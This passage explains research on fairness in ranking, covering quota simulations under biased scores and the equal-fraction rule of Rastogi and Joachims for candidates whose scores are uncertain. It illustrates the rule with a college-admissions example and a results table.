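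In another simulation, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam itself underrated women, and they raised the women's scores until both groups had the same average. They then admitted 10,000 people using the original scores. Requiring between 11% and 19.4% women raised the average true score of those admitted, and 15% was best. A minimum proportional to women's share of the candidates, about 25%, would have lowered the average, probably because men's scores were more spread out, which gave men more of the very highest scores even after the correction. Equal averages are therefore not enough to justify a proportional minimum.

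The argument also requires the order within each group to be right. If employers underrate some women more than others, the rule may promote the wrong women. Celis and colleagues also point out that a hiring manager biased against a group can still refuse to hire anyone from it, whatever the ranking.

### Scores that are less certain for one group

Scores can be right on average and still disadvantage a group. Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, imagine a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. Staff review the applications in ranked order. A model has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and it gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them a 10% chance.

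Under the model, the expected number of qualified applicants is 990 from the majority and 200 from the minority. If the staff review applications from the highest probability down, they will fill the college with majority students before they reach a minority application. The 200 qualified minority applicants have no chance of admission, even though the probabilities are accurate for both groups.

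Rastogi and Joachims propose that every prefix should contain the same fraction of each group's expected number of qualified people. Their algorithm sorts each group by probability, then fills each place with the next person from whichever group keeps the two fractions closer together. Applying the rule to the college gives the following approximate results.

| Order of review | Applications reviewed to fill 500 places | Qualified majority applicants admitted | Qualified minority applicants admitted |
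|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 556 | 51% | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 49% | 5% |
| Equal fractions of the qualified | 1,302 | 42% | 42% |
| Random | 5,042 | 42% | 42% |

Proportional representation hardly helps because nine out of ten minority applicants whom the staff review are unqualified. Equal fractions give qualified applicants from both groups the same chance of admission as a random order would, and the staff review about a quarter as many applications. That is still more than twice as many as when they sort by probability. Rastogi and Joachims prove that their algorithm comes close to the most efficient order with the same degree of balance. In this example, their bound on the difference is about one qualified applicant at any point in the list.

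In a smaller example from the paper, each of two groups has four eligible people in expectation, but the model has much better information about one group. Sorting by probability puts 3.3 eligible people in the first four places on average, and the equal-fraction rule puts 3.0 there, a loss of 9%. Giving each group exposure in proportion to its total relevance also fails to balance the fractions. Both groups get the same total exposure, but one has 8 members and the other 17, so most of the smaller group is pushed to the top.

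For readers who view exactly k entries, the click-proportional rule in Singh and Joachims's linear program requires the first k places to contain equal fractions of each group's total relevance. Rastogi and Joachims's equal-fraction rule requires this for every k. Any falling attention curve describes a mixture of readers who view different numbers of entries, so a ranking that met the equal-fraction rule exactly would satisfy the click-proportional rule under any such curve. A single list can meet the equal-fraction rule only approximately.

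The rule depends on strong assumptions. The probabilities must be accurate within each group, and the reviewers must recognise every qualified applicant without bias. The analysis also places each person in only one group.

### When each argument holds

If the scores are biased against women, a woman who scores 0.55 is more likely to be relevant than a man with the same score, so a fairness rule can put more relevant people near the top. If the scores are accurate but uncertain, the two are equally likely to be relevant, and sorting by score finds as many relevant people as possible. A fairness rule then lowers utility, and the argument for it is that qualified people from both groups should have the same chance.

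A site can check its scores for bias by comparing the outcomes of people from different groups who have the same score. LinkedIn's predictive parity standard is a test of this kind. If women do better than men with the same scores, the scores are too low for women. If the outcomes match but most women's scores lie close together while men's are spread out, the model may have less information about the women. If the outcomes match and the model has equally good information about both groups, neither problem is present, and the utility losses calculated from the scores are real.

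The distinction between bias and real differences matters because some rules respond to both in the same way. The equal-fraction rule compares each group with its own total, so β cancels out. For the three men and three underrated women, it produces the alternating order, which is the best order by true relevance. It also alternates the groups when the women's relevance really is 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and the men's is about 0.8, and readers then lose 11% of the utility.

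Checking outcomes works only if the outcomes are unbiased. Clicks and hires are employers' decisions, so a model trained on biased decisions may predict them equally well for men and women while still underrating women. A site also learns little about people it ranks too low for employers to see. Rastogi and Joachims expect their rule to help because it moves candidates whose relevance is uncertain up the ranking, so more of them get reviewed, and the results can be used to train a better model.
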